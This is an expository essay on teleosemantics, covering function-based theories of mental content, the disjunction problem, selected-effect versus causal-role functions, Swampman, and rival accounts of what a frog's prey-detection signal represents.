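# Teleosemantics and whether meaningful content requires a biological history

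## Content, error and the question of history

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that explain what thoughts and perceptions are about by appeal to functions, like those biologists ascribe to hearts and glands. On such a theory, a brain state is about cats because of what that state, or the system that uses it, is for. Most defenders add that what a thing is for depends on its past. On this view, hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau each published a version in 1984, and Fred Dretske published another in 1986. All three tried to explain how a physical state can be about something, and how it can be wrong about it.

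### Aboutness and the possibility of error

A belief that the weather in South Bend is dreary is about South Bend. The blue stripe on a map of the town is about a river, and the needle of a gas gauge is about the gasoline in the tank. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, and these examples come from Speaks (2007), *Intentionality*. Intending to do something is just one case of intentionality among many. A representation's content is what it is about, or the condition under which it is true or accurate. The belief that Saturn has forty-five moons is true if Saturn has forty-five moons and false otherwise, and that condition is its content.

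It is odd that anything has content. As Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics*, the vehicle of a belief about the moons of a distant planet is an arrangement of neurons inside a head, and nothing obvious connects those neurons with the moons. Roderick Chisholm sharpened the puzzle in the 1950s by contrasting thought with physical relations, which hold only between things that exist. The sun cannot shine on a garden unless both exist, yet a child can love Santa, who does not. The common reply is that representations of things that do not exist have parts that stand for things that do, as a representation of a unicorn combines those of a horse and a horn. This reply has its own problems, but it lets a theory of content start with simple cases, such as representations of cats.

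Even in simple cases, a state with content must be capable of error. A state is a belief that today is sunny only if it would be false on a rainy day. Paul Grice called the relation between smoke and fire natural meaning, which leaves no room for falsehood. If the smoke in a forest means fire, there is a fire. Likewise, if a child's spots mean measles, the child has measles, but anyone can say "Colleen has measles" when Colleen is well. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, uses this capacity to misrepresent to distinguish intentional states from smoke and tree rings.

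Suppose that out of the corner of your eye you see some crumpled paper blowing down the street, and you see it as a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses this case to separate three things:

- The **representation** is the state of your brain. By convention, philosophers write its name in capitals, so it is a CAT.
- The **target** is the thing to which you apply the representation on this occasion, which is the paper.
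- The **content** is what the representation is true of, which is cats.

The paper is not a cat, so target and content do not match, and that mismatch is the misrepresentation.

Robert Cummins illustrates his term "target" in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996) with a chess program that looks a few moves ahead. The program needs a description of the position that those moves would produce. It mistakenly describes a different position, which happens to be a stalemate, and so rejects the move it was considering. The description fits a possible position exactly, and is an error only because the program needed a description of another one. "Error lives in the gap between target and content," Cummins writes, and the gap exists only if target and content are fixed independently of each other. Cummins holds that function fixes the target, while teleosemantic theories are mainly about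 the content.

### The crude causal theory

Resemblance is an old but poor explanation of what gives CAT its content. A portrait and its sitter resemble each other, but the portrait represents the sitter and not the reverse. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she stood in front of the camera. This suggests that content depends on causation. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) lists causation's attractions: it is a natural relation if anything is, it runs only from cause to effect, and it connects one particular thing to another.

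The simplest theory along these lines is the crude causal theory, on which a representation represents whatever causes representations of its type. Apply it to the paper in the street:

1. Cats cause CATs, so cats are among the things that CAT is true of.
2. On this occasion, crumpled paper causes a CAT.
3. Whatever causes CATs is among the things that CAT is true of, so crumpled paper is too.
4. The content of CAT is therefore "cats or crumpled paper".
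5. The thing in the street is indeed a cat or crumpled paper, so your CAT is true.

The token therefore no longer counts as a mistake. The same is true if the cause is a fox at dusk, a dose of LSD or a blow to the head, because each cause becomes part of the content. Jerry Fodor gives a more general version of the argument. Suppose situations of type S cause most tokens of a symbol R, and situations of another type T cause the rest. R then correlates better with "S or T" than with either alone. If correlation determines content, R represents the disjunction "S or T", and the tokens that T causes are correct. This is known as the disjunction problem.

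Cummins (1989), in the chapter *Covariance II*, objects to defining a mental state's content by its reliable causes alone, because people can be reliably wrong. If someone always mistakes shrews for mice, shrews reliably cause a mental state that is still a mistake about shrews.

In 1981 Dretske proposed that a symbol gets its content during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that only S-situations prompt it. Later uses can then be false. Fodor objects that nothing clearly marks the end of learning, and that the proposal leaves no way for innate representations to be false. His main objection concerns a T-situation that causes the symbol after training. Presumably a T-situation would also have caused it during training, had one occurred. Dretske's correlations are meant to cover such hypothetical cases, so the training established a correlation with "S or T", and the later use again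 counts as true. One could reply that the teacher would have corrected the pupil, but then the symbol's content depends on the teacher's intentions, which themselves have content that needs explaining.

Fodor's main objection depends on counting merely possible causes. A theory on which only actual past causes count would avoid that step, though not necessarily the others. This is one reason to find an appeal to history attractive.

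### Causes that involve no mistake

Mick's talk about a childhood pet dog reminds Scott of a childhood pet cat. Talk of a dog has caused a CAT in Scott, but nobody has made a mistake. The crude causal theory still gives the wrong result, that CAT has the content "cats or talk of pet dogs". The cause can also be another thought. In *Naturalizing Content*, Boghossian gives the example that musing about horses can lead someone to muse about cows. Similarly, asking someone what kind of animal is named Fido prompts a thought of dogs, but "dog" does not mean "dog or question about Fido". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* observe, the person who answers has no false belief.

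These cases show that a theory cannot handle error just by saying that a state's content is whatever causes it when nothing goes wrong, because thinking consists of thoughts prompting other thoughts, and this happens when nothing is wrong. Boghossian presses this objection against function-based theories in particular, since a mind that drifts from horses to cows is not malfunctioning. The objection is a good one against any theory that defines content as whatever causes a state when the system works properly. A defender can restrict that definition to perception and let CAT keep its perceptual content in thought and memory. Other function-based theories do not define content this way.

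### Original and derived intentionality

A simpler answer to why CAT means cat is that somebody takes it to mean cat. This is right for many things. "%" means percent, and a red octagon at a junction means stop, because people have settled on using them that way. A thing's intentionality is derived if it depends in this way on minds that use or interpret the thing, and original if it depends on no other intentionality.

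Thoughts cannot all have derived content, because that would mean, as John Haugeland put it, that "the meanings of our thoughts derive from the meanings of our thoughts" (quoted in Cummins 1989, in the chapter *Mental Representation and Meaning*). If a sentence has its content because speakers connect it with a certain thought, and that thought has its content because a further thought interprets it, the series never ends. Putting the interpreter inside the brain doesn't help, because some subsystem would then need beliefs and intentions of its own, and ordinary beliefs and intentions are already puzzling.

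Most writers in this field therefore accept a rule that Fodor formulates this way: a theory of content should complete the sentence "R represents S if and only if C", where the condition C contains no semantic words, such as "means", "refers" or "true", and no intentional ones, such as "believes" or "intends". To naturalize content is to give a theory of this kind. Dretske could not appeal to the teacher under this rule, because the teacher's wish to reward the right answers is an intentional state. Fodor worried that without such a theory, aboutness might have no place in the natural order. Cummins cares less about that and accepts the rule for a methodological reason. Cognitive science explains thinking by appeal to representations, so it would be circular for it to explain representations by appeal to thinking.

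Teleosemantics is for those who think that aboutness needs an explanation and that the explanation must not itself appeal to aboutness. Not everyone accepts this. Boghossian asks why a property must rest on the properties that physics recognizes in order to be real, and finds no obvious answer. Many philosophers hold that conscious states are about things by their nature, a view Papineau calls "seductive but fundamentally misguided".

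### Functions as the standard of correctness

When a voltmeter with corroded terminals reads zero, we treat the reading as wrong because the meter's function is to measure voltage. We don't conclude that zero means "no voltage or corroded terminals". Fodor compares the meter with a coin in someone's pocket, whose diameter varies slightly with the temperature of the air and the warmth of the body. The coin has no function, so we cannot say whether it represents the air temperature and misrepresents it when its owner has a fever. In Fodor's examples, correct readings can be clearly distinguished from wrong ones only where there is a function.

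However, the voltmeter has its function because people made it for a purpose, and the theory cannot appeal to purposes. It needs functions that don't depend on a mind, and biology seems to supply many. The pineal gland, for example, has the function of secreting melatonin, and a damaged gland that secretes none still has that function but fails to perform it. The gland can succeed or fail at its function without anyone having intended anything. Teleosemantic theories base the standard of correctness for representations on this difference between success and failure.

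Fodor thought in 1984 that natural functions of this kind were the way out, and saw a price. If a state's content is whatever causes it when the mechanism behind it works normally, then a mechanism that works normally can never produce a falsehood. That is hard to believe. The eyes of someone who glimpses paper and sees a cat may be in perfect order. (Fodor was willing to pay, but by 1987 had moved to a different theory, one that relies on relations between causal laws.)

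Papineau's version avoids this problem because it bases a signal's content on what the signal leads its users to do. Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, which make them run into the trees, look up and look down respectively. Papineau supposes that the monkeys are so cautious that clouds and airplanes set off most of the eagle calls. On the crude causal theory, the call would then mean "eagle or cloud or airplane". But looking up benefits the monkeys only when there is an eagle, so on Papineau's version the call means that an eagle is about. Most of the calls are therefore false, even though every monkey is working as it should. The call can still be worth having, because a false alarm only wastes a glance, while missing an eagle may be fatal. Something can have a function that it rarely performs. The function of sperm is to fertilize eggs, for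 example, though nearly all sperm die without doing so.

This may not fully solve the disjunction problem. Boghossian holds that the facts about function become indefinite exactly where they are needed to settle whether a state means "cow" or "cow or horse". The proposal does at least have the right form, since it provides a standard that a state can fail to meet and does not assume a mind that sets the standard.

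### The question of history

Most defenders of teleosemantics explain how the gland can have a function that nobody intended by appealing to an etiological theory, on which a thing's function is the effect for which past selection favored things of its type. Content then depends on the past, so two creatures that are physically identical from the skin inward can differ in what they think about. The extreme case is Swampman, which Artiga (2012) describes as a creature that is produced by lightning in a swamp and happens to be a microphysical match for a normal human. Many people feel sure that Swampman, which would walk and talk like one of us, would have thoughts, but a historical theory implies that it has none.

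Someone who accepts that result must still decide which histories count. The selection process must not depend on anyone's thoughts, or the theory would be circular, but it need not be natural selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan allows that selection among cultural items can confer functions, Papineau appeals to learning, and Dretske appeals to conditioning within a single animal's life. Justin Garson would add selection among brain structures. These processes all occur in living things, but it is not obvious that a history must be biological to confer functions. Training also changes the internal states of an artificial system, such as a language model, according to the results those states produce. But engineers choose the training with a purpose in mind, which brings back the problem with the voltmeter.

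## What it is for a trait to have a function

Biologists say that a zebra's stripes have the function of deterring biting flies, and they often mean this to explain why zebras have stripes. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, points out that this is odd, because deterring flies is an effect of having stripes, and an effect can't bring about its own cause. A theory of functions has to make sense of such explanations. It also has to explain how a thing can have a function it can't perform, and for teleosemantics it must do both without appealing to anyone's purposes.

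### Wright's two clauses

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if and only if:

1. Z is a result of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

This definition stood out for its simplicity, since philosophers were used to definitions "at least six lines long and four variables deep", as Godfrey-Smith puts it. Having a heart results in both pumping and a thumping sound, so both effects satisfy clause 1. But we have hearts because they pump, not because they thump, so only pumping satisfies clause 2.

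Wright wanted a single formula for organs and tools that both creationists and Darwinians could use, so he left open what kind of process the "because" refers to. As a result, the formula counts some effects as functions when they are not. If a man grips an electrified pole, the current running through his body can make it impossible to let go. The current is a result of the grip, and the grip continues because it lets the current through, so by Wright's formula the function of the grip is to let electricity run through him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Wright later conceded the point and added that the effect must be a "virtue", which in the case of natural selection means an adaptive effect. This excludes the pole case, but outside biology the amendment requires an account of which effects are good, and that may be no easier to give than an account of functions.

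Clause 1 causes a different problem. A diseased heart that cannot pump does not result in pumping, so by the formula pumping is not its function, and it is then hard to see what is wrong with the heart.

Wright denied that "X is there because it does Z" is about what things like X did in the past. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, objects that Wright never explains how a truth about what hearts do now could cause hearts to be here now.

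### Functions as selected effects

Later etiological theories mostly drop clause 1 and take the "because" to refer to past selection. The idea has forerunners. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, finds it in a French philosopher who wrote at the start of the twentieth century and counted intelligent design as a kind of selection. The best-known definition for parts of organisms comes from Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*. Slightly simplified, the proper function of a part is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that

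- contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in passing on genes, whether through their own offspring or their relatives'), and
- caused natural selection to favor the genotype that produces the part.

The definition removes the puzzle about effects and causes because the effects of earlier stripes explain why zebras have stripes today. Those stripes kept flies away, so striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones. The man's grip on the pole has no function under this definition because it doesn't come from a line of earlier grips that spread by conducting electricity.

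The definition relies on a distinction between the effects a trait was selected for and those that merely came along with it. Every ancestral heart that pumped also thumped, so selection preserved organs that did both. But only the pumping kept animals alive, and a silent heart that pumped equally well would have served them just as well. Hearts were therefore selected for pumping and not for thumping. Thumping isn't a function of the heart even though doctors now use the sound to diagnose disease, because a trait's function depends on past selection and not on present usefulness.

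Millikan's definition is broader. Roughly, an item has a direct proper function if it is a copy of earlier items that performed that function, partly because of the features copied, and if it exists because they performed it. The definition doesn't require genes, so words and customs can have direct proper functions too.

Robert Cummins had already argued in *Functional Analysis* (1975) that any explanation of this kind misunderstands evolution. His example is the contractile vacuole, a small sac that freshwater protozoans use to pump out excess water. He observes that a protozoan has one because its genes specify one, and the mutations that produced those genes occurred regardless of what the sac would do. Selection can remove an unsuccessful genetic plan but cannot rewrite it. Some marine protozoans even have the vacuole though they have no excess water to pump out.

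Cummins is right about mutation, but selection does affect which plans remain to be inherited. Garson therefore takes a function to explain, in part, why a trait still occurs in a population at all. On this view, a function need not explain why every member has the trait, although that is usually what we want to know, as when we ask why all zebras have stripes. Garson's example is the ruff, a wading bird. About one percent of male ruffs look like females, and selection can keep a type at such a low frequency. The unusual features of these males have functions even though most males lack them.

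### What Harvey didn't know

William Harvey discovered what hearts are for more than two centuries before Darwin published a theory of natural selection. Wright and several others concluded that the meaning of "function" cannot involve selection, because Harvey understood the word without knowing about selection.

Millikan replies that the theory was never meant to capture what people have in mind when they use the word "function". Millikan considers the search for such definitions "a confused program, a philosophical chimera, a squaring of the circle". The theory is a theoretical definition, like the chemist's statement that water is H₂O. Harvey could recognize a function without knowing what made it one, just as people could recognize water long before they knew any chemistry. Such a definition can fail, as it did for jade, which turned out to be two different minerals. Millikan claims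 that one kind of history, by contrast, lies behind nearly everything we ordinarily say has a function.

Neander thinks it's a mistake to defend the theory this way, because conceptual analysis has a proper place in the philosophy of science. The concept to analyze is the one biologists use, and if that means present-day biologists, Harvey's ignorance is again no objection.

How much an imagined case like Swampman can show depends on whether a definition of function is meant to analyze a concept or to say what functions are. Intuitions about imagined cases are evidence about a concept but much weaker evidence about what a thing is, just as our willingness to call some other clear liquid "water" would not show that it was water. A theoretical definition must still be justified by what it explains, so Millikan's approach does not make the theory immune to criticism.

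### Malfunction, and norms without an "ought"

On a selected-effect theory, a heart's history determines whether it has the function of pumping, so a heart can have that function even when its present condition leaves it unable to pump.

Millikan thinks the main advantage of looking to history is that it explains how defective things can still belong to their categories. Many of our categories group things by function, including can openers, kidneys and mating displays, and all of them have defective members. Resembling working members is neither sufficient nor necessary for belonging. A piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being one, and a can opener built on an entirely new principle is still a can opener, even if it never opens a can. Saying that typical members perform the function doesn't explain why the others belong, and in some categories the typical member fails,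 as most mating displays may well do when they attract no mate.

Philosophers often call functions "normative" because a trait is supposed to perform its function. Garson means by "normative" only that a trait with a function can fail to perform it, which implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. The hooks on a tapeworm's head have the function of gripping the host's gut, and a tapeworm without them is defective, but nobody has a reason to repair it. In this respect a functional norm is like a statistical one, since calling someone "below normal height" describes them without criticizing them.

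David Hume warned against deriving statements about what ought to be from statements about what is. If calling a belief false meant that someone ought not to hold it, a theory of content based on natural history would seem to break Hume's rule. Defenders of teleosemantics reply that truth and falsehood, like function and malfunction, are purely descriptive. A descriptive standard is enough to distinguish a correct representation from an incorrect one, but explaining why we should care about believing what is true would need a separate argument.

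### Traits that change their use

Penguins and emus descend from birds whose wings were selected for flight. If any past selection is enough to give a trait a function, then a penguin's flippers and an emu's tiny wings still have the function of flying, and they are malfunctioning because they can't perform it.

Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith avoided this result in the 1990s with modern-history theories, which count only recent selection. On these theories, flight is no longer a function of the flippers because selection for flight stopped long ago. There is little reason to give priority to the original use instead. The tiny bones of the mammalian ear, for example, evolved from jaw bones, and Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) ask in *Sex and Death* what could justify giving special status to the first of many selection pressures.

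On a modern-history theory, a trait that has become universal keeps its function only if selection continues to maintain it. Selection usually does, by removing harmful mutations as they appear. But selection requires variation, and there may be none for a time. Peter Schwartz suggested that a trait keeps its function during such a period as long as it remains useful. This is sensible, but it concedes that present usefulness can maintain a function, even if selection still has to create it.

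Changes of use also bear on a charge of circularity, which Bence Nanay pressed. To find a heart's function, we look at what selection favored hearts for. But if something counts as a heart because of its function, we have to know the function before we know whose history to look at. Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg answered with a procedure that does not assume the function:

1. Trace the lineage to which the trait belongs, following the mechanisms of inheritance that connect ancestors' traits with those of their descendants.
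2. Cut the lineage wherever selection for a given effect starts or stops.
3. Give the trait that effect as a function only if there was selection for it within the trait's own segment.

Penguin flippers descend from the wings of flying birds. Selection for flight ended in the penguin lineage before the flippers appeared, so flying is not their function.

Tracing a lineage of forelimbs requires some way of matching a part in the parent with a part in the offspring, so one might object that we must already know what counts as a forelimb. Biologists match parts by inheritance and development, even where functions differ, as when they identify a human arm, a pigeon's wing and a penguin's flipper as versions of the same limb. This seems to answer the objection, provided that the matching never relies on function.

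### Causal-role functions

Cummins's own account does not refer to history. An assembly line can build a product because each worker or machine on it can do some simpler task, and that task is its function on the line. A part has the function of doing F, relative to an analysis of how a larger system does G, if the part can do F and the analysis correctly explains G partly by appeal to that ability. Relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and wastes, the heart's function is to pump.

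On Cummins's account, a part's function depends on which capacity of the system is being explained. The circulatory system can make a characteristic noise, for example, and the heart's beating explains the throbbing in it. Cummins replies that this analysis has little point, because the heart's capacity is hardly simpler than the system's. The method is most useful when very simple parts, organized in a complicated way, produce something sophisticated. Cummins admits that this is a matter of degree, which he says "may be philosophically disappointing" but can't be avoided.

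On Cummins's account, a part has a function only if it can perform it. Whatever has the function of pumping "must be capable of pumping". A capable heart may fail to pump on some occasion, but a heart that loses the ability also loses the function. Some supporters accept this and hold that biology can do without the concept of malfunction. Others define malfunction statistically, as falling short of what is typical for parts of that kind. This definition has difficulty with sperm, which typically fail to perform their function.

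The two accounts also disagree about working traits. Cummins imagines pigeons for which flying wastes energy, because they have no serious predators, plenty of food and no need to migrate. He would still call flying a function of their wings, because the wings explain how they fly. On a modern-history theory, the wings would eventually lose that function.

I̶t is tempting to ask who is right about the pigeons, but the two sides may be answering different questions.

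Millikan (2021) calls Cummins's sense of "function" equally legitimate and complains that writers keep treating the two senses as rivals. Garson likewise separates a minimal sense, on which a kneecap's function is whatever activity its structure makes possible, from the proper sense. In the minimal sense, a crushed kneecap doesn't have the function of extending the knee, so it isn't malfunctioning. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that physiologists use both a minimal and a normative notion to explain how bodies work, and that neither is quite the one Cummins defined. If so, malfunction matters to the study of living bodies as well as their evolution.

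A theory of content has less freedom in choosing an account of function. We want to say that a damaged visual system gets things wrong even when it cannot register what its states are supposed to register, and causal roles alone provide no standard for calling this an error.

### Functionalism and teleofunctionalism

Causal roles are also central to functionalism, the view in the philosophy of mind that a state is a pain or a belief because of what typically causes it and what it causes in turn. On a simple version, pain is the state that injury produces and that makes a creature wince and withdraw. What the state is made of doesn't matter, so creatures with very different nervous systems can share it.

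If a state's role consists of what the state is actually disposed to do, functionalism has the same trouble with defects as Cummins's account. A person whose pain stopped producing the usual reactions would no longer have pain. Functionalists such as David Lewis therefore spoke of a state's typical or normal role, partly to allow for pathology. That raises the question of what makes a role normal.

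Teleofunctionalism holds that a state belongs to a mental type because of the role that selection favored such states for playing. It keeps functionalism's idea that roles define mental states and that different materials can fill the same role. It also takes from the selected-effect theory a standard by which a state can belong to its type even when it fails to play its role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that teleofunctionalism and ordinary functionalism are closer than they first appear, because a selected effect can also be described as a disposition for which a trait was selected. They still differ over Swampman, which an ordinary functionalist can credit with mental states because it has all the right dispositions, even though it has no history of selection.

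## Five theories of how functions fix content

A frog snaps at flies and at almost anything else small, dark and moving. A signal from its visual system triggers the snap. The signal might represent a fly, food, or only something small, dark and moving. Philosophers often use this case to compare theories of content because the frog is simple, and because those who agree about functions can still disagree about what the signal represents.

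### What the frog's eye responds to

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibers of a frog's optic nerve while moving objects in front of its eye. They found four main groups of fibers, which respond to sharp contrast, small convex shapes, moving edges and dimming. The fibers that respond to small convex shapes do so most strongly when a small dark object enters their part of the visual field, stops, and then moves in jerks. They did not respond when the researchers waved a color photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and the two moved together. The researchers were tempted to call these fibers "bug perceivers".

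Lettvin and colleagues also report that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move, and that any small moving object can easily fool it. The word "fool" implies that the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet, and not every theory of content agrees that it does. Philosophers usually simplify the physiology to a single signal, R, which the visual system produces when something small and dark moves past, and which makes the frog snap in that direction.

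### Dretske: what a state has the function of indicating

Dretske starts with a relation that he calls indication, which resembles the relation between smoke and fire. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the definition, a state of type R indicates a condition C if and only if

1. C obtains, and
2. the probability of C, given R, is one, provided that certain background conditions hold.

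Dretske calls the background conditions "channel conditions". For a gas gauge, they would include sound wiring and a charged battery.

Under clause 1, nothing can indicate a condition that doesn't obtain, so indication can't be mistaken. Dretske therefore proposed in 1986 that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state can have this function and fail to perform it, as the corroded voltmeter does, so it can be wrong.

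Requiring a probability of one causes trouble in the frog's case. Suppose that in ancestral frogs, flies caused nine out of ten signals and drifting seeds caused the tenth. The probability of a fly, given R, was then 0.9, so by the definition none of those signals indicated a fly, not even the nine that flies caused. But if R never indicated flies, selection can't have favored it for indicating them. Something small, dark and moving was there all ten times, so R could at most have the function of indicating that.

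We could restore the result that R is about flies by counting the absence of drifting seeds as a channel condition, but we would need a reason to do so other than wanting that result.

The strict definition therefore favors the answer "something small, dark and moving". Dretske was more cautious about such simple creatures. He considered the similar case of bacteria that steer by magnetism and concluded that the function of such a detector does not settle what it represents. For a time he held that determinate content requires an ability to learn.

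### Millikan: what the consumer needs

On Millikan's theory, every representation stands between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which uses it to guide its behavior. Natural selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. A beaver that splashes its tail on the water as a warning is a producer, and the nearby beavers that dive for cover are consumers. The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. In the frog, the visual system produces R and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue consumes it. Millikan doesn't require a signal to guarantee anything.

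Millikan finds a signal's content by asking how its consumers performed their function on the past occasions that helped to preserve them. Diving at the sound of a splash helped beavers survive when danger was nearby, but otherwise only wasted energy. Danger is therefore part of the explanation of how diving did its job, which makes it what Millikan calls a Normal condition. She capitalizes "Normal" to distinguish it from "usual", since a Normal condition may be rare. A splash means danger even if most splashes, like the eagle calls in Papineau's example, are false alarms.

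The splash also means danger at a particular place and time. A splash at one pond this morning represents danger at that pond this morning. In general, a splash at location *l* and time *t* represents danger at *l* and *t*. Millikan calls such a systematic correspondence a mapping rule, and holds that a signal gets its content from the rule for the whole set of signals it belongs to.

Honeybees follow a richer rule. When a bee that has found nectar performs a "waggle dance" in the hive, the direction and length of its run correspond to the direction and distance of the nectar. A rule like this gives content even to signals that have never occurred before. If no bee has ever danced at exactly 42.5 degrees to the vertical, the first dance at that angle still has the function of sending other bees off at 42.5 degrees to the direction of the sun. Shea (2018) credits this observation to Millikan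 in *Representation in Cognitive Science*.

The function of the frog's tongue mechanism is to provide food. When it did so in ancestral frogs, R corresponded to food within reach. Millikan therefore concludes that R means "frog food here, now", so R is false if the frog snaps at a pellet. R isn't about the light that food reflects or the image on the retina, because neither feeds a frog.

But a successful snap required oxygen and a certain amount of gravity as well as food, and we don't want R to be about oxygen or gravity. Several interpreters of Millikan answer that a signal's content includes only the conditions specific to it. Oxygen is excluded because it is there, and the frog needs it, whether or not R occurs.

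A harder objection is that eating a fly did a frog no good if the fly carried a deadly infection or a crow was standing nearby, so R seems to mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the visual system can't have the function of producing a signal that matches this condition, because nothing that reaches the eye carries information about it. This reply gives the signal's producer a part in fixing content. Many readers had thought that only the consumer mattered in Millikan's theory, but Millikan rejects that reading.

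The reply may not work. If most of the small moving things a frog meets are both nutritious and uninfected, the light from them carries some information about both properties.

### Papineau: desires first

Papineau originally designed his theory for creatures that have beliefs and desires, and it has two steps:

1. A desire is for the effect that led past selection to favor the ability to form desires of that type. The selection can be evolutionary, or it can be learning from rewards.
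2. A belief's content is the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desire with which it is working.

Suppose you want food, and a belief makes you look in the fridge. By step 1, the desire is for food because its function is to get you food. Looking in the fridge will get you food if there is some there, so by step 2 the belief is that there is food in the fridge.

A belief can be false even when acting on it succeeds. Papineau imagines a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, unaware that it has dried up, and drinks from a pool it happens to find on the way. The monkey's belief is false because its own function was to fit the monkey's behavior to water in the stream, and the stream was dry.

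The fridge example leaves out the other beliefs you act on, such as beliefs about where you and the fridge are. To include them, Papineau applies step 2 to whole sets of beliefs, then works out the content of each belief by comparing the sets in which it occurs. But even if every belief in a set is true, the action can fail for lack of oxygen or gravity, which you may have no beliefs about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the rule needs a further change and that it is unclear what the change should be.

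Step 1 has problems too. A desire for food leads to eating, which leads to the absorption of nutrients, which leads to survival, and selection favored the desire because of all these effects. Papineau chooses among them using Neander's idea of a specific function. We divide a system into parts, divide those parts again, and stop when the component that interests us first appears. Its specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have at that level. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. Delivering oxygen is also a function of the heart, but the lungs share it, and a failure to deliver oxygen may be due to them. Likewise, the desire for water has performed its specific function once water is in the body, even if a diseased stomach then makes the water useless.

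Frogs probably have no desires. Papineau cites physiological research according to which separate channels of visual information guide a frog's prey-catching, its avoidance of obstacles and its escape from looming threats, and no central system weighs one against another. For years he took this to mean that R has no determinate content. In 2016 he adopted a more general rule that covers creatures without desires. If a consumer whose purpose is E responds to R with behavior B, then R represents whatever condition ensures that B brings about E. The specific function of the frog's prey-catching system is to catch flying insects, since other systems swallow and digest them. Papineau therefore concludes that R means "flying insect in that direction".

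This is close to Millikan's verdict, and the two agree about pellets. They would differ about worms, which are food but don't fly.

### Neander: the cause to which a system should respond

Neander returns to the causes of a signal and limits the theory to perception. A sensory system has what Neander calls a response function if selection favored it for reacting to one thing by doing another. For example, selection may have favored a visual system partly because red things cause it to enter a certain state, RED. Producing RED in response to red things is then one of the system's functions, and RED means that something red is present.

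Light is a complication. A red thing affects the eye only by way of the light it reflects, so selection must also have favored the system for responding to that light. Neander's rule therefore has two clauses. A sensory state R represents C, and not some nearer cause such as the light from C, if

1. selection favored the system for producing R in response to C, and
2. in case selection also favored it for producing R in response to the nearer cause, it did so because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way around.

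The frog's visual system responds to an object's size, darkness and movement, but not to its nutritional value. Selection can't have favored frogs for a sensitivity that no frog had. Neander therefore concludes that R means "something small, dark and moving". Food explains why responding to such things was worthwhile, but it isn't part of what R represents.

On this theory, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has not misrepresented anything. But R is false when a frog with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. Neander also argues that scientists need this kind of content to explain how a frog's vision works. The fibers that Lettvin and colleagues studied seem to fit this view well, but their recordings are only evidence of what triggers the signal, and Millikan and Papineau can accept that evidence too.

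The theory has trouble with some perceptual content. We judge how far away things are partly from visual cues that correlate with distance without being effects of it. Todd Ganson argues that Neander therefore can't explain how we see distance. Thoughts about the future raise a similar difficulty, since future events don't cause present thoughts. This isn't a counterexample to a theory of perception, but it means the theory can't simply be extended to thought.

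### Shea: task functions and exploited relations

Shea also starts with simple cases, such as the unconscious processes that guide your hand when you reach for something, and sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states. His idea is that a system's internal states have content when the system performs certain tasks by exploiting relations between those states and the world. This requires an account of what counts as a task, which he gives in three definitions:

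- An output of a system is a **robust outcome function** if the system produces it in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of different relevant external conditions.
- An output is a **stabilized function** if producing it has systematically contributed to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it, or has contributed through learning to the system's disposition to produce it, or, where the system is an organism, has contributed to keeping that organism in existence. In the evolutionary case and the last one, the contribution must be direct.
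- An output is a **task function** if it is a robust outcome function and is also either a stabilized function or something that a person intentionally designed the system to produce.

Shea includes design for completeness, although it can't explain original intentionality.

A squirrel that raids a bird feeder fits the definitions. Getting nuts is a robust outcome because the squirrel reaches them from different starting points, despite the wind and a collar meant to keep squirrels out. It is also a stabilized outcome because nuts keep squirrels alive and reward whatever the squirrel did to reach them. A ball that only shakes will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but this outcome isn't robust because the ball isn't responding to any input. If a plant closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, that outcome isn't robust either, though it would meet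 the first condition for robustness if a change in the light had the same effect.

In a reply to critics, Shea explains that robustness and stabilization tend to occur together because the processes that stabilize outcomes also favor robust ones. Having internal states that stand in useful relations to the world is a good way to produce an outcome robustly.

One such relation is correlation. For Shea, R carries information about C if

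P(C | R) ≠ P(C),

that is, if the presence of R makes C more or less likely than it would otherwise be. This is much weaker than Dretske's probability of one, and a signal that is wrong most of the time can satisfy it. To be exploitable, a correlation must also hold for a single underlying reason throughout the region where the system operates, so that its having held in the past is not just a coincidence.

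A state correlates with many things, and Shea holds that it represents those whose correlation with it directly explains how the system performs its task functions. In the frog, R correlates with little black things, but this explains how frogs get fed only if we add that little black things are often nutritious flying objects. R's correlation with nutritious flying objects explains the frog's success without that addition. Shea therefore concludes that R means something like "nutritious flying object at that location". "Flying insect at that location" would do just as well, and he sees no reason to expect such a simple system to distinguish the two.

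The other relation is structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states match relations among things in the world. For example, each "place cell" in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region, fires when the rat is in a certain place. Cells for neighboring places come to activate one another, and on Shea's account the rat uses these links to work out the shortest route to food. When two such cells fire together in this process, they represent that the two places are close together.

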